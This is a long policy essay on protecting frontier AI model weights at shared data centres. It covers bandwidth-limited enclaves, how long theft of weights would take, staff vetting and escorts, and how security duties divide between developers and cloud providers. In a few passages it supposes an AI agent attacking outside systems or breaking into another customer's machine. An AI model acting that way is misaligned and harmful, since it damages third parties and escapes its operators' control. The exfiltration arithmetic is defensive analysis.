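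The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the facility, whereas government secure rooms need approval from a government official. One of the draft's open questions is whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

Each Weight Enclave has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. The limit is meant to let the model's answers out but not a useful copy of its weights, which are far larger. It still works if an intruder takes over every computer in the enclave, provided they can't alter the limiting device. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit and leave each organisation to set it based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

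Suppose the model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Suppose also that the thief uses the whole connection day and night, doesn't compress the weights, and isn't noticed.

- At 100 megabits per second: 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds, or about 1.9 days
- At 1 megabit per second: 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days

A thief could finish the theft over a weekend at the higher limit but would need six months at the lower one. That gives the operator more time to notice, and the developer may have a better model by then.

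The lower limit also restricts legitimate use. If each token of text takes 32 bits and each user receives 50 tokens per second, 1 megabit per second can serve about 625 users at once, and 100 megabits per second can serve 62,500. A research team could work within the lower limit, but a popular chatbot couldn't run from a single enclave under either. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. Even a commercial service can operate under some limit, since Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun restricting outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, though it didn't publish the figure.

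An operator also has to add up the limits on all its enclaves. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each can send 1 megabit per second, a thief who has broken into all ten could copy a different tenth of it from each and finish in 18.5 days. A smaller model would take less time to steal, with 100 gigabytes taking just over nine days at 1 megabit per second. A bandwidth limit is nearly useless for protecting algorithmic secrets, which may fit in a short message.

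The limit makes it hard to train one model across several sites. Enclaves at different sites can't connect directly, and any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Microsoft's plan to train across Atlanta and Wisconsin over fibre would break the rule. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They consider the effect on distributed training a major unresolved question.

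A thief could also use a physical drive, because 2 terabytes fits on a device smaller than a matchbox. A bandwidth limit is therefore useful only if the Red Zone's doors, searches and staff rules make it hard to carry a copy out.

### Which of these documents bind anyone?

None of the zoning documents discussed here binds a private developer or cloud provider by itself. The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis, NIST Special Publication 800-239, is also a preliminary draft, released in July 2026 with comments due by September 25. It lays the groundwork for later guidelines and sets no requirements.

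Two NIST documents on supercomputers are final but voluntary for private organisations. Special Publication 800-223 (2024) describes itself as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements". Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adapts 60 existing security controls for supercomputers. It starts from NIST's moderate baseline, which is meant for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It is therefore a sensible starting point for a university cluster but a weak one for a model that foreign intelligence agencies want. The SL5 draft builds on the stricter baselines that the US government uses for classified work.

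ETSI, a European standards body, has published a technical specification for companies that design AI computing platforms. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) includes isolation between accelerator resources, encryption of models and protected startup. It groups its security components by layers of hardware and software, so it would help more with the first two rows of the table than with halls and buildings. The specification is finished, and a designer who claims to follow it must meet its requirements, but using it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

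RAND's 2024 report also describes measures for each of its five security levels. SL3, the middle level, is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and may be a more realistic target for shared commercial sites than SL5. These measures are recommendations too. A regulator could adopt any of these documents, but would have to add rules for separating a frontier tenant from everyone else on the site, which none of them covers.

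### Dedicated sites or zoned sharing?

The main argument for dedicated sites is that they make it easier to prove that other customers can't reach the weights. If only one developer uses a site, and the site has its own management plane, an inspector doesn't have to check whether a bank's server could reach the weights through a forgotten connection. The bank also has no frontier duties, because it doesn't use the site. Frontier developers already rent on a scale that makes this practical, as Anthropic did when it rented all of Colossus 1. Some protections also have to be built into the facility from the start. For this reason, the SL5 Task Force wants facilities ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to the full level of security within six months of deciding to.

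Zoned sharing makes more sense for serving customers. A developer needs copies of the model in many regions, and a few racks may be enough in some of them. Requiring a separate building in each region would be expensive and could push developers to serve whole continents from one or two places. Sharing also lets other customers use capacity that a developer doesn't need yet. Dedicated sites are easier for spies and saboteurs to identify as targets, although data centres of this size are hard to hide anyway.

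A dedicated site is also vulnerable if the provider operates it remotely through its ordinary management plane. The site still uses an identity service shared with the provider's other customers, and an attacker can reach the machines without going near the building. A regulator who could require only one kind of separation for a theft rule should therefore choose a separate management plane over a separate building.

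I think a dedicated site is best used for training and research on unreleased models, because that work is concentrated in a few places and doesn't need public access. For serving models, whole machines in a locked hall with a separate management plane are probably enough against criminals and most insiders. Nobody has shown that they would be enough against a leading intelligence agency, and there is no public test of a frontier cluster zoned this way.

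Neither arrangement fully protects a tenant whose landlord is also a competitor. At Colossus 2, a separate hall could keep SpaceX's technicians away from Anthropic's machines only if SpaceX, which owns the site, gave up its right to enter the hall.

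## Deciding which staff are covered

A rule that requires background checks, monitoring or escorts also has to specify which staff they apply to. A locked hall and a separate management plane keep out people with no key and no account, but guards, repair technicians and administrators have a key or an account. On a shared site, many of these staff work for a company other than the developer.

A legislator could use an *employer test*, which covers everyone who works for a particular company or team. A *presence test* covers everyone who enters a particular place. An *ability test* covers everyone who could expose, alter or release a protected asset, wherever they are and whoever pays them.

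### Six people, three tests

The table applies the tests to six people who work on a frontier model in a rented hall.

| Person | Works for the developer? | Enters the hall? | Could affect the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher who starts training runs from an office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Site technician who replaces failed servers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud administrator in another country | No | No | Yes |
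| Security guard who controls the hall's doors | No | Yes | Yes, by letting someone in |
| Chip vendor's engineer who writes firmware | No | Rarely | Yes, if nobody else checks the firmware |
| Cleaner | No | Yes | Only when alone with the machines |

None of the six people gets the same result under all three tests. The employer test is the easiest to apply, because the developer's payroll already lists everyone it covers, but it leaves out five of the six and includes the developer's accountants. Extending it to the cloud provider's employees would add the administrator, along with thousands of people who never work on a frontier machine.

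The presence test works well against someone who wants to plant a listening device or steal a drive, but it misses remote administrators, who may be able to copy the whole model from another continent.

The ability test fits the harms best, and an operator can apply it with the same graph that traces systems. Each person is a point on the graph, with arrows to everything they could take over through their account, keys or physical access. Job titles then matter very little. A researcher who can only query the model through a narrow interface has no path to its weights, but a colleague who can read the checkpoint files does.

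The test is also the hardest to keep accurate, because one change to a permission can bring someone into scope. It covers people far up the supply chain too. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends vetting firmware providers, but a developer can't realistically investigate every engineer at Nvidia. Requiring a second person to check and sign each firmware release would be more practical, since no single engineer could then alter the cluster unnoticed.

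### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

US nuclear power plants combine presence and ability. Section 73.56 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, covers four groups:

- people who may enter a plant's protected or vital areas without an escort
- people whose duties let them take electronic actions, "either on site or remotely", that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness
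- people who carry out the plan for defending the plant, such as armed guards and alarm station operators
- the officials who review everyone else's access

An AI rule could copy this list with few changes. The second group would include the remote administrator. The fourth group, the reviewers, is easy to forget, but a corrupt reviewer could approve any number of spies. The list covers these people regardless of who employs them. A plant can rely on a contractor's vetting programme, but only the plant's licensed operator can grant unescorted access.

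To vet an applicant, the operator must confirm their identity, question past employers, review their credit history and criminal record, and speak to references outside the family. Applicants also take a psychological test, and those in the most critical jobs have a clinical interview. Once they have access, staff must report their own arrests and any worrying behaviour by colleagues, and about once a year they take refresher training on what to look for.

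The operator makes the final decision at a power plant. But for some jobs involving special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, the commission itself has to authorise the person, according to the regulations reproduced by FindLaw.

Parts of the power plant rule may soon change. In June 2026 the commission proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with broader performance standards. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) lists access authorisation among the subjects of the proposal. The commission estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry a combined $45 million to $52 million a year, approximately. As of September 1, it planned to publish the final rule on January 12, 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

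Laboratories that hold select agents leave the first decision to the government. Nobody may have access until the FBI has completed a security risk assessment and a federal agency has granted approval, which lasts up to three years. The FBI mainly checks whether the person is in a prohibited category, such as people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives and most nationals of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism. This is feasible partly because access is limited to a few registered rooms.

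A clean record doesn't show what someone will do later. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who was authorised to work with anthrax, had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial. Since 2012, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents have also had to assess each person's suitability themselves and keep assessing it.

### The SL5 draft's five levels

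The draft SL5 standard uses all three tests. It first applies the employer test, giving every position in the organisation a sensitivity level, though engineers at outside suppliers also receive levels. It then uses the ability test to set the level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of model weights. It uses the presence test to decide who needs an escort.

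| Level | Vetting | What the person agrees to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Two-person approval, giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews with the person and their references | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

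Each level adds obligations to those of the level below. Even SenL-1 staff have to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of custodians' activity on restricted systems. The organisation repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, a small difference given how much more harm a custodian could do.

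SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone (the draft's hardened area for protected information) without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time. At least two authorised people must be present. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The organisation can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers.

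Requiring two people matters because vetting sometimes fails. In August 2014 somebody at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium drained the oil from a turbine, which put a reactor out of service for months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one. A second person in the room might have prevented it, though two people can also conspire.

This protection needs a lot of staff. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week (2 × 168), or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Because Red Zones include researchers' workstations on the protected network, a SenL-4 researcher would need an escort at their own desk. A developer would have to promote most of its researchers to SenL-5, hire many escorts, or keep most researchers off that network.

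Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt it is enough. A company can search only the records it may lawfully see. It can't check an applicant against intelligence files, and US law bars most private employers from using polygraph tests. A foreign intelligence service could send a recruit with a real degree, a clean record and sincere references. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law. The nuclear and pathogen rules support this suggestion, because both give the government a direct role in vetting people for access to some of the most dangerous material.

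### When the escort can't judge the work

Escorts let a site admit people it hasn't vetted, which saves a lot of effort. In July 2025 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that escorting can work badly when the visitor is a software engineer.

The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China. Department officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the cloud directly, but the Microsoft manager who handled the negotiations told ProPublica that this would have cost too much. Microsoft instead spent nearly a decade using "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances.

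An engineer in China would open a request, meet the escort on a video call and send the commands to run. The escort would then paste them into the government's system. One contractor advertised the escort job from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required. The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges with China-based staff each month.

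A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system told ProPublica that if someone sent a malicious script called "fix_servers.sh", escorts "would have no idea". He added that it could do only limited damage and that the arrangement at least provided a recording and a witness. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it also reviewed requests internally. ProPublica did not find that any of the engineers had attacked the government, but it would be hard to know if one had.

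Within days of the report, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for this work, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). The Pentagon sent the company a letter of concern and opened an investigation. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention foreign engineers, so a reviewer working from that plan could not have questioned the arrangement.

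Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain the department's systems, ProPublica reported. The department's revised requirements are less strict: they bar staff from adversarial countries but allow other foreign engineers under escort. According to ProPublica, the escort "must be technically qualified" in the system concerned, and logs must identify the escort, the engineer and the engineer's country, and record the commands and any changed settings.

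The original arrangement formally satisfied the citizenship rule because an American typed the commands. An ability test would also cover the engineer in China, because his commands ran on the government's machines unless the escort spotted a problem.

Escorting works much better for the cleaner than for the chip vendor's engineer, because almost anyone can see that a cleaner has opened a server. The engineer's escort would have to understand firmware, and even an expert can miss a well-hidden flaw. The SL5 draft's rule on escorts requires the highest clearance and a log, and it should also require technical competence. For remote work, an operator could go further and accept only scripts that its own staff have tested and signed.

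### Employment law, nationality and shared staff

The simplest way to exclude foreign spies would be to exclude all foreigners, and something close to this happened at Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

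A permanent rule of this kind would have serious drawbacks. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It proposes looking at people's conduct and contacts instead. US arms export rules already use such a test in some cases, based on whether an employee regularly travels to certain countries, has business there or stays in touch with their officials. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face an investigation closer to the one for a government security clearance.

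Nationality still matters under export law, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employee who needs a licence cannot take part in the controlled work until it is granted.

Employers can also break the law by vetting staff too strictly. US law generally bars them from rejecting people because of national origin, and protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status. Both protections have exceptions for certain security requirements in a statute or executive order. A developer that only follows a voluntary standard may not be able to use those exceptions, which is a good reason to put vetting duties in law. In 2023 the Justice Department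 sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum on the mistaken ground that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Privacy law limits how employers can investigate staff. A California employer that hires an outside firm to look into someone's character must tell the person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. A witness told a US Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company doesn't want to show a suspected spy its assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with personnel vetting among the support agencies may offer AI companies.

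Such help may be of little use for staff abroad. EU data protection law lets private employers process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. An American agency may also have no information about a technician who has always lived in Poland. Thiergart and colleagues leave open what should count as equivalent screening for non-US staff, and whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in California and Illinois.

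Cloud providers often cover nights by passing work between offices in different time zones. An administrator in Dublin may hand over to one in Seattle, and each may look after thousands of customers. Confining this work to one country would require night shifts. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which only EU residents operate, shows that a large provider can work under a similar restriction. For most frontier sites, a named group of vetted administrators in two or three countries would be cheaper. The provider would have to block the rest of its support staff from accessing the frontier cluster's support requests.

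### Vetting fewer people by removing access

A provider can also shrink the list by taking access away. Suppose 400 administrators can each reach the weights alone, and one person in a thousand would steal them for a foreign state. If the risks are independent, the chance that the group contains at least one such person is:

- 400 people, no vetting: 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%
- 400 people, vetting that catches half of the thieves: 1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 18%
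- 40 people, no vetting: 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 4%

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. Removing 90% of the access reduces the risk of theft more than vetting that catches half of the thieves, and it spares 360 people an investigation into their debts and friendships. The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of a smaller group, because a foreign service would concentrate on recruiting the remaining 40. Those 40 still need careful vetting, which the provider can better afford for a short list.

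The main objection is that an administrator who normally has no access could gain full access in an emergency. If the identity service fails, for example, whoever is on call may use a "break-glass" account, a powerful login that bypasses the usual approvals. An attacker might cause a fault to bring this about.

Refusing any emergency access can prolong an outage. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled the engineers' usual remote tools, so the company had to send people to the sites, where security measures against intruders slowed the repair.

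The select-agent rules treat anyone who could get hold of a pathogen as already having access. An AI rule could likewise cover everyone who might receive emergency access, even if they have never used it. The provider would vet its whole on-call list in advance. The break-glass account would expire after a few hours and alert a second person as soon as someone opened it.

Emergencies are also a reason to have different rules for stopping a model than for copying it. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two-person approval when public safety needs an immediate response. If an AI agent is attacking outside systems, one operator should be able to shut it down without waiting for a colleague, while exporting its weights should still take two people. Allowing one-person shutdown makes sabotage easier, because a single disloyal employee could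 halt a training run. That risk is probably acceptable for most developers, since they can restart from a checkpoint but can't recover a stolen model.

Nobody can vet firefighters in advance, so the operator has to let them in and record who entered. Before putting a frontier model back on the machines, the operator has to check them for missing drives, added devices and altered firmware.

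## Dividing duties between developer, cloud provider and other customers

A developer can vet its own researchers, but on rented machines it can't interview the provider's administrators or check the firmware they install unless the provider agrees. The provider controls the hardware but normally can't tell what a tenant is training. Giving a duty to a company that can't perform it will produce little more than paperwork, so legislators have to base the division on what each company can see and change.

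### What each side can see

Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already record who each customer is, which machines it rents and for how long, how much power those machines draw and how much data passes between them. Some also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't normally see the customer's code, training data or settings, partly because their terms typically let staff look at customer data only to keep a cluster working or when the law compels them.

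Billing records can show whether a customer could have carried out a large training run. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At 16-bit precision, the most they could perform is:

40,000 × (9.895 × 10^14) × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Chips never reach their maximum speed for a whole training run. At 34% of the maximum, the rate Heim and colleagues assume, the total is about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold of 10^26, but at 32% it is just under. (They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs around 60,000 H100s, but by this arithmetic 60,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10^26.) The invoice therefore shows only that the customer might have crossed the threshold. Measurements from the chips could narrow the total, but wouldn't by themselves show whether the customer trained one large model or five smaller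 ones.

A developer can use confidential computing to hide its weights from the provider, but the better this works, the less the provider can check. Heim and colleagues hope the same hardware could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

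### Who can perform each duty

The table covers three arrangements. A developer with its own fleet owns the machines and controls the building. In a rented cluster, the provider controls both the machines and the building. In the third arrangement, the developer runs its own machines in a building leased from a landlord.

| Duty | Own fleet | Rented cluster | Leased building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
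| Physical security | Developer | Provider | Landlord for the fence and entrance, developer for its own hall |
| Firmware | Developer | Provider | Developer |
| Identity | Developer | Provider for its administrators, developer for its own staff | Developer for logins, landlord for building badges |
| Weight encryption | Developer | Developer, using hardware the provider supplies | Developer |
| Run approval | Developer | Developer; the provider can check only the approximate size | Developer; the landlord sees only power use |
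| Incident reporting | Developer | Both, because each has different logs | Developer for the machines, landlord for break-ins and power faults |
| Shutdown | Developer | Developer can stop a job, provider can cut off the customer | Developer can stop a job, landlord can cut the power |

The first column is the simplest case, but it has no second company that could notice when the developer breaks a rule. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties both gain from false reports. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections and rules that keep the two sides of the business independent. These measures apply to Google and SpaceX, which host their own training.

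A single site can fit more than one column of the table, as it would if Lambda leased a facility for the machines it rents to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the problem "becomes fractal" once an analysis goes beyond sites with one owner and one tenant. A regulator could manage this by requiring the developer to file a completed table for each site, with company names in the cells. An inspector would first check any cell that is blank or names two companies.

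### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies already divide security duties with their customers under what they call *shared responsibility*. Amazon's version makes the provider responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider typically handles locks and guards, firmware updates, the disposal of old hardware, firewalls and the isolation of customers from one another. The customer protects its own data, trains its staff and decides which of them get access.

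The model was partly a response to customers who thought that moving to a cloud made security someone else's job. Nextgov's *NIST Invites Comment on Guidance for Who Gets to Access What* (2020) quotes a NIST draft as stating that "data is never controlled by cloud providers". This is a useful warning to careless customers, but it doesn't accurately describe who can reach the data.

Two breaches show how the model works in practice. In 2019 a former Amazon employee exploited a badly configured firewall at the American bank Capital One and copied data on about 100 million people from Amazon's cloud. A banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million. Amazon paid no fine, though two senators argued that it had left a known weakness in its service. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, the fault was Microsoft's, and its customers could not have prevented it. The State Department noticed the intrusion because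 it paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed mailbox logs. Customers without those logs would have had trouble noticing it, so a duty to report incidents achieves little if customers must pay extra for the logs.

NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, does not divide the duties much further. In it, Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" and give each party one sentence. Tenants need to keep their applications and data private, model owners need to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators must protect the data centre from malicious code and attacks by tenants. A frontier developer in a rented cluster is both a tenant and a model owner.

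The draft's measures mostly apply to "an AI data center" or to "organizations", without specifying which company should act. For example, under the draft, data centres that host a model should try to detect customers who use its answers to train an imitation. They should also log users' questions and the model's replies, and have a person approve a model before it goes into production. A developer with its own machines can do all three. A provider that only rents out machines would have to read the conversations of the developer's customers to do the first two, and approving the model is the developer's decision.

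In its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein interprets the NIST draft as a form of shared responsibility that puts more emphasis on operators. The firm expects that the final version could enter government procurement rules and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications did. It urges companies to comment on how NIST assigns responsibilities. No comments appear to be public yet.

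Industry groups have raised similar points about other NIST drafts. ITI (2023), which represents large technology companies, complained that a draft of NIST's general cybersecurity framework gave shared responsibility only one bullet point. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected that draft guidance on the misuse of AI models addressed only developers and not the rest of the supply chain. If companies make the same argument about SP 800-239, they will ask for a clearer division of duties, though each may prefer that the harder duties go to someone else.

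### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Heim and colleagues want the law to give cloud providers four roles:

- As *securers*, they protect the premises, hardware and networks.
- As *record keepers*, they keep information on who used which machines, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
- As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared.
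- As *enforcers*, they refuse, slow down or cut off customers who break the rules.

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips and declares that it will train several small models. A record keeper would only file the declaration. A verifier would compare it with the power use and network traffic, ask for an explanation if these suggested one large run, and tell the regulator if the answer was unconvincing. An enforcer might refuse to start a large run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. Banks do similar work when they report suspicious payments, as do airlines when they refuse to let a passenger board.

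Some roles are more feasible than others. Heim and colleagues consider record keeping easy, since providers need most of the data for billing. They think good security at both companies would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a government-backed hacking group. Providers can readily cut off a customer's account, but they can't identify and stop one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data.

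Verification is less certain. Researchers trained software on measurements from a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, and it identified the type of AI model behind a job with about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that these jobs were more uniform than those on a commercial cloud, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are undeclared frontier training runs, and its software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 9 or 10 of the undeclared runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so about five out of six flags will concern innocent customers. A provider should therefore question a flagged customer before reporting it.

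In 2023, before Heim and colleagues published their scheme, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security objected to a broader US government plan to make cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The committee said the plan would do little against hackers, would harm privacy and would make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers only the few customers who work at frontier scale. This answers the objections about privacy and cost well, but it is weaker on effectiveness, because a customer with something to hide can disguise its work or divide it among several providers. Heim and colleagues argue that disguise wastes computing, and that a customer would need more than ten providers to train a next-generation model without any of them seeing a run above the threshold. Both points assume that the threshold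 stays just above the current frontier, but a fixed threshold will fall behind as the frontier advances.

The legal basis has also weakened. The American case study relied on the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked, and the customer checks in the newer export rule don't apply to computing rented inside the United States.

Duties are also harder to divide when the provider competes with its tenant. At Colossus 2, SpaceX would verify Anthropic's training. It would learn when its competitor was starting a large run and roughly how large, and it would have a lawful excuse to interrupt the run. A provider that competes with its tenant should keep the records but leave the checking to an independent auditor. It should cut the tenant off only in an emergency or on a regulator's order.

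### Passing duties down by contract

California's SB 53 binds the developer but not its cloud provider, so the provider has to protect the model weights only if a contract requires it. Lawyers use the term *flow-down* for when each company in a chain puts a duty into its contract with the next. US defence contractors, for example, must report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the same clause in subcontracts that involve protected information. EU data protection law requires a company that processes data for someone else to impose the same obligations on its own subcontractors, and the company remains liable to its client if they fail to meet them.

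A security warning can take days to reach the developer when it has to pass through several contractors. Suppose a guard company finds a broken lock at a site that a provider leases, and every contract in the chain allows 72 hours for notice. If each company uses the full 72 hours, the landlord hears after three days, the provider after six and the developer after nine. In that time a thief with a fast connection could have copied the whole model. SB 53 doesn't correct for this delay, because the developer's 15 days to report a critical safety incident begin when the developer discovers it.

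Participants at NIST's workshop on AI incidents wanted stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that they stressed access to useful evidence. Contracts for a shared site should therefore let everyone in the chain alert the developer directly, and require the cloud provider to preserve its administrators' logs and hand over the relevant ones at no extra charge.

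A contract also protects only the companies that sign it. Cloud providers' standard terms often limit damages to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. A large developer can negotiate better terms, but no contract between two companies compensates people later harmed by the misuse of a stolen model. Legislators should therefore make providers directly responsible for the duties that only they can perform, such as securing firmware and controlling their administrators.

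A cloud provider may have good reasons to refuse an audit. If it has thousands of customers, it can't let each of them inspect its facilities, and an auditor might see other customers' confidential information. Large providers therefore usually offer a report by an outside auditor instead. Such a report may be enough for a retailer, but it may not cover the particular administrators and firmware that a frontier developer needs to know about.

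If the contract doesn't include a right to audit, the developer can accept the report or switch providers. Even with that right, its main remedies are to sue or end the contract, and a company that uses 100,000 chips at one site can't move that work elsewhere within a month. The EU's financial rules require a bank's contract for critical technology services to give the bank and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the provider, but the parties can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

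European supervisors can also fine a designated provider that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover, which a large provider might be willing to pay.

If a provider refused to admit an auditor, a frontier rule could instead treat the site as unprotected. The developer could not bring new models or start new training runs there until the provider admitted one, and would have a fixed period to move what was already on the machines. The provider would then lose business by refusing. But a provider could also refuse in order to hurt a tenant it competes with, so the regulator would need its own power to order an inspection.

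### The interests of unrelated customers

**Confidentiality.** A retailer on the same campus hasn't agreed to any inspection, but the shared identity service's logs may contain its employees' names, and a network map may show how its systems connect. The provider should replace other customers' names with codes before an inspector sees such records, and the regulator should not be able to pass the information to the tax authorities. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most data to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They note that EU data protection law protects individuals more strictly than companies, which makes records of a developer's chip use easier to share than logs containing the names of the retailer's employees.

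In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of the hosting company DigitalOne removed three of the company's server racks from a data centre in Virginia. DigitalOne said the servers belonged to dozens of customers. The raid disrupted several unrelated businesses, including the bookmarking service Pinboard. DigitalOne didn't own the building and had no staff there.

The shutdown of a frontier model can interrupt other people's work in the same way, depending on who acts and how:

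1. The developer stops the job, which affects only people who use that model.
2. The provider suspends the developer's account, which stops every service the developer runs there.
3. The provider cuts the power or network to the hall, which stops everyone in it.
4. The provider turns off a shared service, such as the one that checks logins, which can lock out customers across the region.

An operator should begin with the narrowest step that will work, but if an AI agent is already attacking outside systems, the operator may not have time to try the steps in order. A separate power supply and network for the frontier machines would make the third step much less harmful to others. The provider should rehearse the steps so that it learns before an emergency if, for example, the frontier hall shares a circuit with the servers that hold a hospital's records. Sometimes an unrelated customer's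 machine has to go offline, for example if an agent has broken into it and is running there. That customer should get an immediate explanation and a copy of its data.

Cloud contracts usually compensate customers for an outage with a credit against their bill. If a retailer pays $20,000 a month and loses $500,000 of sales during a shutdown, a full month's credit covers 4% of its loss. The retailer may not get any credit, because standard terms often exclude events outside the provider's control, which could include a government order.

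The developer is the best company to charge for routine protection, since it gains from the model and can choose a less crowded site. If the provider instead spreads the cost over all its customers, the retailer subsidises the security of a product it may never use. A regulator could require developers to carry insurance that pays other tenants promptly after a shutdown, and let the insurer recover the money from a provider that was at fault. If the government orders a shutdown and the danger turns out not to have existed, taxpayers arguably ought to pay, since the developer would otherwise have a reason to resist a precaution that officials need it to accept quickly. To fund supervision itself, the EU's financial regulators charge designated technology providers fees in proportion to their turnover.

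### Do these duties favour the largest providers?

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a provider's size. Suppose a separate operations team, audits and record keeping cost $30 million a year. That would be 0.03% of revenue for a provider that takes in $100 billion a year, but 10% for one that takes in $300 million. Amazon already runs separate clouds for governments and can reuse what it has learned. Developers may also avoid small providers if a failed audit would force them to move. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that higher barriers to entry could concentrate power among the largest providers, several of which also build or invest in frontier models.

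However, the same researchers expect the overall effect on competition to be limited, because the duties would apply only to providers with enough hardware for frontier-scale work. A company with that much hardware is not a small business. $30 million a year is minor compared with Lambda's $41.3 billion contract with Anthropic. A specialist that gives one developer a whole site may even find compliance easier than Amazon would, because it has no other customers, such as banks or retailers, to keep separate from the model. A recognised certificate could also help a new provider win customers who would otherwise trust only well-known providers.

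The second argument is stronger for training, where the contracts are huge. It is weaker for serving, because a regional provider might host a frontier model on only a few racks, and the fixed costs could push it out of that market. Exempting small providers would be a bad solution, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights and would look for it where protection was weakest. Heim and colleagues suggest public standards and open-source verification tools, which would lower the fixed costs for everyone. A regulator could also let small providers share an auditor or hire a larger company to monitor their frontier machines, although some would then depend on a competitor for security.

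## Keeping the boundary accurate as capacity changes hands

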